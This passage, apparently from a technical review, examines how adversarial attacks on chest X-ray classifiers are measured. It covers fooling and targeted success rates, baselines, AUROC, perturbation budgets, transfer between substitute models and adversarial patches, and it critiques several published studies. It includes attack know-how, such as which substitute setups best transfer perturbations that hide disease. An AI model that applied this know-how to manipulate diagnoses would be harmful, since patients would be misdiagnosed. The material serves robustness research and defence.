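$$\begin{aligned}
\text{against clean predictions:}\quad & \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[C(x'_i) \neq C(x_i)\big]\\
\text{against true labels:}\quad & \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[C(x'_i) \neq y_i\big]
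\end{aligned}$$

Here *N* is the number of images, and the bold 1 equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise.

For a perfect classifier, the two versions give the same value. If a perturbation makes it label every image COVID-19, it misclassifies the 200 normal and pneumonia images but not the 31 COVID-19 images, so the fooling rate is 200/231, or 86.6%. A perturbation that makes it label every image normal has a fooling rate of only 131/231, or 56.7%, although it controls the classifier's output just as completely.

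The two versions of the fooling rate can differ when the classifier gets clean images wrong. Suppose it mistakes all 31 COVID-19 images for pneumonia and classifies every other image correctly. Before any attack, the fooling rate is 13.4% against true labels and zero against clean predictions. If a perturbation then corrected those 31 predictions and changed no others, the rate against true labels would fall to zero, but the rate against clean predictions would rise to 13.4%.

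Dong, Fu and colleagues avoid both problems by counting only images the classifier got right before the attack. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that other papers do not require this. Those papers accept any change of answer as a success.

Papers do not always calculate success rates the way they define them. *Vulnerability of deep neural networks for detecting COVID-19 cases* defines the fooling rate as the share of predictions that differ from the true labels, but it reports a rate of 0.4% for weak random noise on a classifier that misclassified 7.4% of the clean images. Under that definition, the noise would have had to correct nearly all of those mistakes, so the published rates probably measure the share of predictions that differ from those on the clean images.

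The error rate before the attack can account for most of a reported success rate. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, Curl, Ampomah and colleagues (2026) tested seven networks on CheXpert and three other medical collections, and counted any misclassification of a perturbed image as a success. The networks had been trained on ImageNet but not fine-tuned on medical images. White-box attacks on the four convolutional networks succeeded on 93.1% to 94.1% of images, and the rate hardly changed as the perturbation budget rose from 2/255 to 32/255. On CheXpert, attacks on the three transformers succeeded on 100% of images, even when the adversarial examples were built on a different transformer.

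Curl and colleagues conclude that success depends little on perturbation size. A simpler explanation is that networks with no training on X-rays misread most of the images even without an attack. The paper doesn't report the error rate on clean images, which would show whether this explanation is correct.

### The targeted success rate and its baseline

The targeted success rate is the share of attacked images that the classifier puts in the chosen class *t*:

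$$R_t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[C(x'_i) = t\big]$$

The perturbation that sends all 231 images to "COVID-19" has a targeted success rate of 100% but a fooling rate of 86.6%. The targeted rate is higher only because it includes the 31 images that were already in that class. Reporting both rates side by side can therefore make targeted attacks seem easier than untargeted ones.

The baseline rate is the value of $R_t$ without an attack. For the perfect classifier, it is 13.4% when the target is "COVID-19" and 43.3% when it is "normal". Hirano and colleagues note that the baseline depends on the mix of classes in the test set and the classifier's errors. It was about 50% for each class in their two-class pneumonia task. In their collection of skin photographs, where most images show ordinary moles, it was about 65% for the mole class, so about two-thirds of the images would count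 as successes without any attack.

The conditional rate leaves out the images that were already in the chosen class:

$$q = \frac{\text{images the attack moves into } t}{\text{images outside } t \text{ before the attack}}$$

Suppose a perturbation aimed at "normal" converts 50 of the 100 pneumonia images and none of the COVID-19 images. The classifier now labels 150 of the 231 images "normal", so the targeted success rate is 64.9%. Before the attack, 131 images were outside that class, so the conditional rate is 50/131, or 38.2%. The fooling rate is 50/231, or 21.6%.

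A reader can often recover the conditional rate from published figures. If *b* is the baseline rate and *r* is the share of images already in the class that stay there, then

$$R_t = b\,r + (1-b)\,q \quad\Longrightarrow\quad q \ge \frac{R_t - b}{1 - b}$$

If half the images in a two-class test set are already in the target class (a baseline of 50%), a targeted success rate of 80% means that the attack converted at least 60% of the other images. The share is exactly 60% if every image already in the target class stays there.

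Dong, Fu and colleagues instead give each image its own target, drawn at random from the wrong classes. An image starts in its target class only if the classifier has already made that exact mistake, so the baseline is close to zero for an accurate classifier. This design is convenient for comparing algorithms. A single fixed target is closer to the fraud scenarios, but its success rate means little without the baseline.

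### Random noise as a control

Hirano and colleagues also tested random perturbations to check whether an attack succeeds because of its pattern or merely because it adds noise. Against their Inception v3 pneumonia classifier, a universal perturbation had a fooling rate of 81.7%, while random noise of equal Euclidean length had a rate of 2.4%, so the pattern accounts for nearly all of the effect.

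Weak noise also gives a rough estimate of the baseline for a targeted attack. In the COVID-19 study, one universal perturbation aimed at "normal" had a targeted success rate of 64.9% on the 231 test images. Random noise had a rate of 45.9%, close to the 43.3% of images that were actually normal.

Stronger noise is a poor substitute for the baseline because it can shift predictions toward one class. When the noise doubled in size, the same classifier labeled about 25% of images as COVID-19, up from about 12%. Papers should therefore report the rate on clean images as well as the rate under noise. Outperforming noise is also a weak test, since even an inefficient attack will usually do so.

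### Confusion matrices

A confusion matrix has one row for each true class and one column for each answer. Hirano and colleagues divide each row by its total so that a rare class is as easy to read as a common one. The perturbation that converts 50 pneumonia images to "normal" gives this matrix:

| True class | Answer "normal" | Answer "pneumonia" | Answer "COVID-19" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal (100 images) | 100% | 0% | 0% |
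| Pneumonia (100 images) | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| COVID-19 (31 images) | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The first perturbation would not have helped an attacker who wanted to hide COVID-19 cases. Another perturbation might move all 31 COVID-19 images and 19 pneumonia images into "normal". That is also 50 images, so its fooling rate, targeted success rate and conditional rate would be the same. But the bottom row of its matrix would be 100%, 0%, 0%, because every COVID-19 image would be classified as normal.

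The published perturbation with the 64.9% rate resembles the first of these, because it converted about half of the pneumonia images and left the predictions for almost all COVID-19 images unchanged. The COVID-19 result has a wide margin of error because there are only 31 images. If they are a random sample, even zero conversions would be compatible with a true conversion rate of up to about 9%, at 95% confidence.

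### Accuracy and AUROC under attack

Accuracy under attack is the share of perturbed images that the classifier labels correctly, or 1 minus the fooling rate against true labels. It reflects both the attack's effect and the mistakes the classifier already made without it. *RobustBlack* (2024) uses the success rate for this reason, and notes that the success rate equals 1 minus the accuracy under attack if the classifier has 100% accuracy before the attack.

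The same paper uses the term robust accuracy only for the share of images on which no permitted perturbation causes an error. Accuracy measured under any one attack is only an upper bound on it, because a stronger attack might cause errors that the first one did not.

Accuracy also depends on the cut-off that turns a score into an answer. AUROC does not, because it uses only the ranking of the scores. If $s_i$ is the score of a diseased image, $s_j$ that of a healthy one, and $n_+$ and $n_-$ are the numbers of each, then

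$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_+ n_-}\sum_{i\,\text{diseased}}\;\sum_{j\,\text{healthy}} \mathbf{1}\big[s_i > s_j\big]$$

with a tie counted as one half. To apply this to the 231 images, treat the task as COVID-19 against everything else, which gives 31 × 200 = 6,200 pairs. Suppose that the classifier's raw scores (logits) lie between 1 and 3 for the COVID-19 images and between −3 and −1 for the others, spread in the same way within each range, and that the cut-off is 0. The same amount of change to the scores can have very different effects:

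| Change to the scores | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1 |
| 4 in the wrong direction on every image | 0% | 0 |
| Plus 4 on every image | 13.4% | 1 |
| Minus 4 on the COVID-19 images only | 86.6% | about 0.5 |

An untargeted attack that uses each image's true label lowers the scores of diseased images and raises those of healthy ones. If the attack is strong enough, every healthy image outranks every diseased one, and AUROC falls to 0. This is why Rao and colleagues found values below chance on CheXpert, some as low as 0.15. At an AUROC of 0, reversing the ranking would still give a perfect diagnosis, because the attack used the labels to decide which way to push each score.

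Adding 4 to every score pushes all 200 other images above the cut-off, so the classifier labels every image COVID-19, but the images' ranking does not change. A universal perturbation can have roughly this effect. A hospital that knew about the shift could restore every original label by moving its cut-off from 0 to 4, if the attacker had perturbed every image. An AUROC close to 1 therefore does not show that a classifier withstood an attack.

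Subtracting 4 from the COVID-19 images alone makes the classifier miss every case and leaves their scores indistinguishable from those of the other images. Accuracy is still fairly high, at 86.6%, because COVID-19 is rare in the test set.

AUROC can also be high despite many false alarms. *CoRPA* uses mean average precision as its main measure because AUROC tends to overstate classifiers' performance when diseases are rare. To calculate average precision for one disease, we rank the images from highest to lowest score, find the share of diseased images among those ranked at or above each diseased image, and average these shares. If 20 of the 200 other images rank above all 31 COVID-19 images, AUROC is still 0.90, but average precision is only 0.41. However, the chance level of average precision is roughly the share of diseased images, here 0.13, so its values are hard to compare between test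 sets where that share differs.

### Success against budget

Each success rate above applies to a single perturbation budget. On the COVID-19 X-ray in the worked example, an untargeted attack and one aimed at "normal" both fail at a budget of 0.005 per pixel and both succeed at 0.05, but at some budgets in between only the untargeted attack succeeds. A paper could therefore report a large gap between untargeted and targeted success rates, or no gap, depending only on the budget used.

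*Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) argues that evaluations should be based on the whole curve of accuracy against perturbation budget, and Dong, Fu and colleagues likewise plot success rate against budget. An attack that looks for the smallest perturbation, such as Carlini–Wagner, gives the curve in one run, because the successes at each budget are the images whose perturbation fits within it. Dong, Fu and colleagues handle fixed-budget attacks such as PGD by searching for the smallest budget that works on each image.

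At a budget of zero, the curve shows the clean error rate if success is measured as a fooling rate against true labels. For a targeted attack, it shows how often the classifier already gives unaltered images the target label. With an unlimited budget, an attacker could replace the whole image with one that gets the desired answer, so the success rate should reach 100%. If the curve levels off below that, the search has missed successful attacks and the classifier is weaker than it looks. The budget at which the attack succeeds on half of the images is the median smallest perturbation, one of the summary measures that Carlini and colleagues describe.

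The curves for two classifiers can cross: Dong, Fu and colleagues found on everyday photographs that one defended classifier could be more robust than another at one perturbation budget and less robust at a different one. Which classifier was more robust could also depend on the number of attack steps, so the researchers plot success against steps or queries too. A classifier whose accuracy reaches zero after 100 steps resists an attack better than one whose accuracy reaches zero after 10.

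Comparing papers also requires a common unit, which is often missing. Curl and colleagues rescale their images to run from −1 to 1 and give budgets such as 8/255, but do not state which scale the budgets use. A budget of 8/255 is 8 grey levels on a scale from 0 to 1, but only 4 on the scale from −1 to 1, which is twice as wide.

Hirano and colleagues express the budget as a percentage of an average image's norm. For their chest X-rays, a 4% budget under the L-infinity norm lets each pixel change by up to about 10 grey levels. Under the L2 norm, the same 4% limits the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation to about 1,630, which has no fixed equivalent per pixel. Euclidean length also grows with image size. A uniform change of 8/255 has a length of about 7 on a 224 by 224 pixel greyscale image and about 32 on a 1024 by 1024 one.

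### How the measure changes the ranking of chest X-ray classifiers

The choice of measure can determine which classifier appears most robust. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Chest X-ray Classification* (Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues, University of Luxembourg, 2023) reviewed 16 peer-reviewed papers on attacks against chest X-ray classifiers. All 16 used a single dataset, nine tested only two-class tasks, and nine tested only one network architecture.

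Their own experiments covered seven classifiers, each with outputs for 18 diseases. Six used the DenseNet-121 architecture. Five of these were each trained on one collection: ChestX-ray14, CheXpert, PadChest (about 160,000 X-rays), MIMIC or RSNA. The sixth was trained on the first three combined, as was the seventh classifier, a ResNet-50. The test images were random samples of 5,120 from each of those three collections. The main attack was untargeted PGD with 25 steps and a budget of 1/255, which is one grey level if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

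Because an X-ray can show several diseases, Ghamizi and colleagues measured how far the *k* highest-scoring labels overlapped with the *k* highest true labels:

$$\text{acc}_k = \frac{|\,\text{top}_k(\hat{y}) \cap \text{top}_k(y)\,|}{k}$$

Here $\hat{y}$ stands for the 18 scores and *y* for the 18 true labels. The six DenseNet-121 models scored as follows under white-box attack on ChestX-ray14 images:

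| Training data | Top-1 accuracy | Top-3 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ChestX-ray14 | 13.8% | 21.4% |
| CheXpert | 1.6% | 6.3% |
| PadChest | 8.3% | 34.9% |
| MIMIC | 8.2% | 27.9% |
| RSNA | 8.1% | 21.2% |
| Combined | 4.8% | 32.1% |

The model trained on ChestX-ray14 ranks first in robustness by top-1 accuracy but fourth by top-3 accuracy. Its top-1 accuracy also varied with the test images; it was 34.4% on CheXpert images and 3.3% on PadChest images.

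Architecture had no consistent effect either. On CheXpert images, the DenseNet trained on the combined data had higher top-1 accuracy than the ResNet (5.6% vs. 2.6%) but lower top-3 accuracy (19.1% vs. 30.9%).

These scores are a less reliable measure of the attack's damage because the paper doesn't report top-1 or top-3 accuracy on clean images. When Ghamizi and colleagues attacked the ChestX-ray14 model with examples built on each of the other five models, its top-1 accuracy was always between 15.7% and 15.8%. Five different attacks are unlikely to do almost exactly the same damage, so the model probably scored about that low on clean images too.

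The definition may be part of the reason. An X-ray with one disease has 17 true labels tied at zero, so two of its "top three" true labels depend on how the software breaks ties. On an X-ray with no disease, even the top label is arbitrary.

Ghamizi and colleagues present their results as evidence against earlier reports that PGD succeeds on 100% of chest X-rays. The earlier results they cite include two-class tasks scored by ordinary accuracy, so the two sets of figures measure different things and cannot directly contradict each other.

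Raising the perturbation budget from 0.5/255 to 4/255 also gave conflicting results, with top-3 accuracy falling from 34.6% to 13% but top-1 accuracy rising from 3.8% to 8.1%. A larger budget cannot make a classifier more robust, since the attacker need not use all of it. Ghamizi and colleagues suggest that 25 steps were too few to search the larger space.

The paper also tested a targeted version of PGD, which pushed each image towards diseases that rarely occur together with its highest-scoring disease. The ChestX-ray14 model's top-1 accuracy fell to between 2.7% and 3.1%, depending on the loss function, compared with 13.8% under the untargeted attack. The paper does not restate the budget for the targeted runs, so the difference may not be due to the target alone.

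The measures gave conflicting results here too. In one targeted run, the PadChest model had the highest AUROC of the six models, 0.78, but a top-1 accuracy of 0.19%. Ghamizi and colleagues call the ChestX-ray14 model the most robust by AUROC, but the PadChest model did better in their results under two of the three loss functions. The RSNA model was the most robust by mean squared error, although its top-1 and top-3 accuracy were both zero.

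## How well do single-image attacks work on chest X-ray classifiers?

An attacker who has the weights of an undefended chest X-ray classifier can make it misread almost every image by changing pixels by a few grey levels. Attacks made without the weights range from having almost no effect to making the classifier fail almost completely. Much of that difference depends on how closely the attacker's substitute model resembles the real classifier.

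### A pneumothorax classifier under PGD

Finlayson and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50, a 50-layer network pretrained on ImageNet, to separate pneumothorax from "no finding" on ChestX-ray14 images. They excluded "no finding" images from patients who had a pneumothorax on another X-ray, and used about 85% of patients for training and the rest for testing. They ran PGD for 20 steps and let each pixel change by at most 0.02. The paper does not give the pixel scale, but this limit is about 5 grey levels if pixels run from 0 to 1, and half that if they run from −1 to 1.

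The transfer test used adversarial examples built on a second, independently trained ResNet-50 and submitted to the first. The study also tested patches, which are visible pictures pasted over part of the X-ray.

| Test images | Accuracy | AUROC | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94.9% | 0.937 | 96.1% |
| PGD, white-box | 0.0% | 0.000 | 100.0% |
| PGD, transfer | 15.1% | 0.014 | 92.6% |
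| Ordinary patch | 92.1% | 0.539 | 95.8% |
| Adversarial patch, white-box | 0.0% | 0.000 | 98.8% |
| Adversarial patch, transfer | 9.7% | 0.004 | 83.3% |

Under white-box PGD, the classifier misclassified every image, with higher confidence than on clean images. So a hospital could not have caught the errors by sending low-confidence cases to a radiologist.

Because there are only two classes, the result holds for both targeted and untargeted attacks. Under attack, the classifier labeled every pneumothorax image "no finding" and every healthy chest image "pneumothorax".

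The 15.1% transfer result is harder to apply to a particular attacker because it combines attacks on healthy images with attacks on pneumothorax images. Healthy images far outnumber pneumothorax images in ChestX-ray14, so the figure mostly shows how often the attack failed to produce a false positive. A clinic that wanted false positives could use the figure almost unadjusted. Someone who wanted to hide a pneumothorax would need the share of pneumothorax images that changed to "no finding", which the paper does not report separately.

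### Adversarial patches

A patch attack concentrates the change in one area and puts no limit on how much those pixels may change. To build the patches, Finlayson and colleagues followed a method that Brown and colleagues had developed for photographs. The attacker looks for the patch *p* that makes the target class *t* as probable as possible on average:

$$\hat{p} = \arg\max_{p}\; \mathbb{E}_{X,L,T}\big[\log p_t\big(A(p, X, L, T)\big)\big]$$

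Here *A* is the operation that rotates and resizes the patch according to *T*, then pastes it onto an X-ray *X* at location *L*. At each step, the attacker draws a training image and a random placement, then adjusts the patch's pixels to raise the probability of the target class. Because the average covers the whole training set and many placements, the patch also works on X-rays the attacker has never seen.

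This attack is targeted by design. When a patch is trained to produce "pneumothorax", the classifier is still correct on X-rays that show a pneumothorax. An accuracy of 0% therefore implies two patches, one trained to produce each class and applied to images of the other.

As a control, Finlayson and colleagues made ordinary patches from the X-rays with the highest predicted probability of belonging to the target class. They pasted these on at random angles and at the same scale as the adversarial patches. Accuracy stayed at 92.1%, so the adversarial patches' effect must come from the learned pattern and not merely from covering anatomy.

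The ordinary patches still did more harm than the accuracy suggests, because AUROC fell from 0.937 to 0.539, close to chance. AUROC cannot be lower than the share of diseased images that the classifier detects multiplied by the share of healthy images that it clears, because every detected diseased image scores higher than every cleared healthy one. At an AUROC of 0.539, at least one of these shares must be 73% or lower. It must be the share of diseased images detected, because most images were healthy and overall accuracy was 92.1%. The classifier therefore missed at least a quarter of the pneumothoraces, although it may have missed some of them without a patch too.

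The patches had a scale of 0.4. If this means 40% of the image's width, a patch covers between an eighth and a sixth of the X-ray, depending on its shape. A radiologist would see it at once, and it could hide the disease itself, so a patched X-ray is not an adversarial example in the medical sense. Patches are more convenient for the attacker than PGD, because PGD needs the digital file of each X-ray, whereas one patch serves for all of them. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that someone could introduce a patch before the image exists as a file, for example by sticking it to the lens of a retinal camera. A digital fingerprint taken at capture would not reveal the change. They did not test a physical patch on an X-ray machine.

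### Ten attacks that stop when the answer changes

Asgari Taghanaki, Das and Hamarneh (2018), in *Vulnerability Analysis of Chest X-Ray Image Classification Against Adversarial Attacks*, compared ten attacks on two larger networks, Inception-ResNet-v2 and NASNet-Large. They merged the fourteen diseases of ChestX-ray14 into a single class, so the task was to distinguish "disease" from "no finding". The test set had 200 images, 93 with disease and 107 without. They trained two versions of each network from scratch, one that summarised small regions of the image by their largest value (max pooling) and one that used their average.

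Five of the attacks use gradients: FGSM, PGD, BIM, DeepFool and L-BFGS, an early optimisation method. Two use the classifier's scores: a local search, which looks for the most sensitive pixels and changes them, and a single-pixel attack. The other three degrade the image with blur, lower contrast or random noise. The transfer test used images built on one network to attack the other. The ranges below cover both networks and both kinds of pooling.

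| Attack | White-box accuracy | Accuracy after transfer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70–73% | – |
| Five gradient attacks | 0–1% | 43–59% |
| Blur | 3–6% | 49–57% |
| Lower contrast | 10–41% | 29–81% |
| Random noise | 14–48% | 36–74% |
| Local search | 32–72% | 38–56% |
| Single pixel | 70–73% | 70–73% |

The classifiers were weak even before any attack. They misclassified about three in ten images, and their accuracy was less than 20 percentage points above the 53.5% that a program would get on these images by always answering "no finding". With only 200 test images, each accuracy also has a margin of error of up to 7 points.

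The near-zero accuracies result largely from the procedure. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues had each attack search for the smallest change that altered the classifier's prediction, with no fixed perturbation budget. Such a search fails only if the prediction stays the same at every strength tried. A classifier that errs after a change of 1 grey level and one that errs only after a change of 30 would therefore both have an accuracy of 0%.

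Blurring the images cut accuracy to between 3% and 6%, but the researchers report that most of the blurred images were easy to spot with the naked eye. Accuracy after an attack can therefore mean little by itself, since anyone can make a classifier fail by blurring an X-ray until the disease is no longer visible. The gradient attacks differ because they cut accuracy to 0% with changes that people found hard to see, though the paper supports this only with a coarse rating of visibility. It does not report the size of the perturbations, which would show how robust the networks were.

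The classifier's confidence after an attack depends on when the attack stops. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues found probabilities of only about 0.50 to 0.55 after successful attacks on diseased images, because the search stops just past the decision boundary. Finlayson and colleagues measured an average confidence of 100%, because PGD with a fixed budget continues after the classifier's answer has changed.

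Stopping early also makes transfer harder, because an image that barely crosses one network's boundary may not cross another's. The transferred gradient attacks lowered accuracy by only 13 to 27 points.

Lower contrast even raised accuracy in one transfer test, from 70% to 81%, possibly because the two networks label faded images in opposite ways. If NASNet-Large labels them "no finding", the search fades diseased X-rays until NASNet-Large mislabels them. Inception-ResNet-v2 would then label the same X-rays correctly if it tends to label faded images as diseased.

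The single-pixel attack changed no predictions. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues attribute this to the lack of colour, since a grey pixel has one value to change instead of three. But Tsai and colleagues later succeeded on some greyscale chest X-rays by changing a single pixel, so the lack of colour cannot be the whole reason. They attacked different networks, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, and the choice of network or the thoroughness of their search may explain the difference.

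### One grey level, five networks

Rodriguez, Nayak and colleagues (*On the role of deep learning model complexity in adversarial robustness*, 2022) varied the attack budget. They trained five networks from random starting weights on 5,863 chest X-rays labeled "pneumonia" or "normal". Four were ResNets with 8 to 50 layers, and the fifth, CBR-LargeT, was a plain network with five convolutional layers. They repeated the training ten times on different splits of the data and attacked about 150 test images from each class. The accuracies below are for a budget of 1.

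| Network | Clean | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBR-LargeT | 96.4% | 88.8% | 88.4% |
| ResNet-8 | 97.4% | 24.6% | 15.1% |
| ResNet-20 | 97.5% | 15.1% | 7.1% |
| ResNet-32 | 97.4% | 5.8% | 0.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 96.9% | 9.4% | 0.8% |

The unit of the budget is probably one grey level out of 255. Rodriguez and colleagues scaled pixel values to run from 0 to 1, but a budget of 1 on that scale would let an attack change any pixel to any value, and no classifier could then have kept an accuracy of 88%. If the unit is a grey level, PGD defeated the ResNet-50 with the smallest pixel change that an 8-bit image file can store.

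The attacks were targeted at the class that the network considered least likely. With two classes, that is the wrong class whenever the network is right, so the result again holds for untargeted attacks. When the network is already wrong, the least likely class is the true one, and the attack would correct the mistake. A perfect attack of this kind would therefore leave accuracy at the clean error rate, about 3%. PGD brought two of the networks below 1% accuracy, so the researchers probably attacked only images that the network had classified correctly, or departed from the stated rule.

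Rodriguez and colleagues advise hospitals that cannot build defences to choose the simplest network that performs well enough, but their evidence is narrower than this advice. They chose the budget in the table because it separates the networks most, so the gap is smaller at other budgets. CBR-LargeT is shallow, but it is not small, since its convolutional layers have about 8.5 million weights. Its depth, its filter size or its lack of the ResNets' skip connections could each explain its resistance. All the attacks were white-box, so the results do not show whether a shallow network also resists transferred examples.

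### What governs transfer

A hospital's classifier is more likely to face transferred adversarial examples than white-box ones, but published results for transferred examples vary widely. *Auto encoder-based defense mechanism against popular adversarial attacks in deep learning* lists eight studies of black-box FGSM and PGD on chest X-rays, including its own. From study to study, the largest loss of accuracy ranges from about 7 to 67 percentage points.

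Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, looked for the causes of such differences. For their chest X-ray experiments, they trained Inception-v3 and DenseNet-121 networks on ChestX-ray14 images of 256 by 256 pixels. Each network had one output for each of the fourteen diseases and one for "no finding". They attacked the networks with untargeted FGSM and PGD and measured AUROC averaged over the outputs. The attacker could not see the classifier's weights or query it.

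Pixel values ran from −1 to 1, so a perturbation budget of 0.02 equals about 2.5 grey levels. With substitute models trained on the same images, that budget lowered AUROC from 0.75 to 0.55 with FGSM and 0.57 with PGD. A budget of 0.06 lowered it to 0.52 with FGSM and 0.45 with PGD. To check whether noise alone explained the drop, Bortsova and colleagues randomly shuffled the pixels in the same perturbations. At a budget of 0.02, the shuffled versions left AUROC at 0.75.

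The researchers also compared the images side by side, without radiologists. Perturbations were easier to see on chest X-rays than on retinal photographs or tissue slides, and at 0.02 they were subtle but visible. Finlayson and colleagues described their PGD attacks as imperceptible, though their budget was at least 0.02 on either of the likely pixel scales. Their description was an informal judgement and may not hold for chest X-rays.

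**Pretraining and architecture.** A developer can train a network from random weights instead of fine-tuning one pretrained on ImageNet. The next table shows AUROC after the attack for each combination of starting weights and architecture, averaged over FGSM and PGD at a budget of 0.02. Without an attack, AUROC was 0.78 for pretrained networks and 0.75 for networks trained from random weights.

| Classifier | Substitute | Same architecture | Different architecture |
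|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | Pretrained | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| Pretrained | Random start | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| Random start | Pretrained | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Random start | Random start | 0.48 | 0.64 |

Attacks transferred best when both networks were pretrained and shared an architecture. Pretraining both networks helped even when their architectures differed. AUROC fell by 0.28 when attacks transferred between pretrained networks with different architectures, about as much as the 0.27 drop between randomly initialized networks with the same architecture.

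Bortsova and colleagues suggest two reasons why pretraining can make attacks transfer better between networks. Pretrained networks of the same architecture start with identical weights, and all pretrained networks keep some of the features they learned from ImageNet. The first reason cannot explain transfer between different architectures, so the second probably plays a part. The results on tissue slides fit this explanation. Pretraining did not improve accuracy there, which suggests that the networks kept little of what they had learned from ImageNet, and attacks transferred less well between pretrained networks than between randomly initialized ones.

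**Training data.** Earlier black-box studies of medical classifiers trained the substitute on the same images as the classifier, which an attacker could do only if those images were public. Bortsova and colleagues instead split the training images into two halves with no patients in common. When both networks had the same architecture and started from random weights, AUROC after the attack was 0.48 if they used the same half, 0.56 if the substitute used the other half, and 0.59 if it used only about half of those images. When the architectures differed, the three values were 0.64, 0.65 and 0.69, so using different data then added little protection.

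These experiments probably understate the effect of private data, because both halves came from the same public collection. If the substitute were trained on another hospital's X-rays, its training data would also differ in equipment and patients.

Classifiers trained on few images were the hardest to attack. The researchers trained some classifiers on 3,989 X-rays and the substitute models on the other half of the collection, which had more than ten times as many images. The attack lowered AUROC from 0.64 to 0.63 for randomly initialized classifiers, and from 0.69 to 0.58 when the classifier and substitute were both pretrained and shared an architecture. But a classifier with an AUROC of 0.64 has little clinical use, so its resistance is not much of an advantage.

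These factors also help explain why the two 2018 studies differ. Finlayson and colleagues gave the substitute the same architecture and ImageNet pretraining as the classifier, which is the best case for an attacker without the weights, and accuracy fell to 15.1%. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues used different architectures and no pretraining, and gradient attacks lowered accuracy by at most 27 points. Their attacks also stopped at the boundary, so the substitutes may not explain the whole difference. Even with a favourable setup, results vary by task. When Finlayson and colleagues repeated their transfer test on other medical images, accuracy fell to 0.01% on retinal photographs but only to 37.9% on skin lesions.

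Bortsova and colleagues conclude that medical classifiers may not be very easy to attack without access to their weights, because the perturbations became visible before they did great damage. If someone might have a motive to manipulate a system, they advise its developers to keep the architecture, starting weights and details of the training data private. They also suggest using custom architectures and random initialization where these reduce accuracy only slightly. In their chest X-ray tests, using random initialization instead of pretraining lowered clean AUROC by 0.03 with the larger training set and 0.05 with the small one. They recommend these measures as a supplement to other defences.

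### Does a chosen answer transfer as well as any wrong answer?

No chest X-ray study appears to have compared targeted and untargeted transfer directly. Bortsova and colleagues and Curl and colleagues tested only untargeted attacks, as did Rao and colleagues on CheXpert. Rodriguez and colleagues used a targeted attack but did not test transfer. The two studies from 2018 used only two classes.

Suppose an attacker uses a substitute model to build adversarial examples aimed at "normal", starting only from diseased images that a hospital's three-class classifier labels correctly. Every targeted success against the hospital's classifier is also an untargeted success, because "normal" is the wrong label for a diseased image. The targeted success rate therefore cannot exceed the untargeted rate on the same examples.

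The gap between untargeted and targeted transfer depends on whether the substitute and the hospital's classifier have the same closest wrong class. An untargeted example that pushes a COVID-19 image towards "pneumonia" on the substitute still succeeds if the hospital's classifier labels it "normal", whereas a targeted example succeeds only if that classifier outputs the class the attacker chose. Pretraining and a shared architecture might therefore matter even more for targeted attacks, but nobody seems to have measured this on chest X-rays. Averaged AUROC cannot be used to measure it, because it does not show which class each image was assigned.

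In a simple experiment, a researcher could build both kinds of adversarial example on one three-class network with the same perturbation budget, test them on a second network, and report how the second network classified the images of each class with and without the attack.

### Tests on current models

The networks in these experiments date from 2019 or earlier. Developers now also use vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and learn how the patches relate, and foundation models, large networks trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks. There is little evidence on how well small perturbations work against these newer systems on chest X-rays.

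*Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging* (2026) tested four compact models on several small medical datasets, including the chest X-rays of PneumoniaMNIST. Performance fell sharply for every model under both FGSM and PGD. ZACH-ViT, the transformer the paper evaluates, had the best average rank under FGSM, but another model, ABMIL, did best on PneumoniaMNIST and had the best average rank under PGD. The paper concludes that ZACH-ViT's design does not by itself solve the problem of white-box attacks.

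The high success rates that Curl and colleagues found against transformers reveal little here, because those networks had no training on X-rays.

Vision-language models take an image and text as input, and can act as classifiers when asked for a diagnosis. *SafeMed-R1* (2025) reports that medically fine-tuned versions did well on clean images, but that PGD on the image reduced their overall accuracy to about 25%. That figure pools eight types of medical image, only one of which is X-ray. Guessing would achieve the same accuracy if the questions offered four choices. An untargeted attack that always worked would bring accuracy close to 0%, so either the attack often failed or it left the models answering roughly at random. Either way, an attacker could not rely on getting a particular diagnosis.

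Other vision-language models classify without any training on the task. A CLIP-type model converts the X-ray and a short description of each possible diagnosis into lists of numbers, then picks the diagnosis whose list is most similar to the image's. *CoDA* (2026) attacked medical models of this type on X-ray, CT and MRI. X-ray appeared the most vulnerable, and for several models the attacks that included distortion succeeded on all or nearly all images. These attacks imitate changes that could occur as an image passes through a hospital's systems, and they alter its appearance more than faint noise does, so their success rates are not comparable with those of PGD limited to changes of a few grey levels.

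*Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images*, the most recent comparison on chest X-rays, compared a new attack that works through an image generator with FGSM, PGD and Carlini–Wagner. On classifiers with a single yes-or-no output for atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung), the new attack lowered AUROC to between 0.39 and 0.56, and the paper reports that it consistently did the most damage. PGD must have left AUROC higher than that, yet white-box PGD had brought AUROC to 0.000 on a two-class chest X-ray task in 2018. The PGD baseline probably had a very small budget or too few steps, unless the 2026 classifiers are far more robust, which the new attack's success makes doubtful.

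## What does an attack aim at when one X-ray can show several diseases?

An attack on a classifier with fourteen yes-or-no outputs can aim for many different wrong answers. If an X-ray shows only an effusion (fluid around the lung) and cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), the attack can make the classifier miss one or both, or report any of the twelve diseases the patient does not have. A success rate means little unless the researcher says which labels had to change and which had to stay the same.

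Song, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Label Adversarial Perturbations*, define both kinds of attack for images that can have several labels. An untargeted attack succeeds if at least one label changes. A targeted attack succeeds if every label in a chosen set *A* changes and every label in a second set *B* stays the same. Labels in neither set may change or not. Each label has only two possible values, so putting a label in *A* also determines its new value.

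For the X-ray with effusion and cardiomegaly, the possible goals look like this:

| Goal | Must change (*A*) | Must stay (*B*) |
|---|---|---|
| Change any label | at least one label, no matter which | none |
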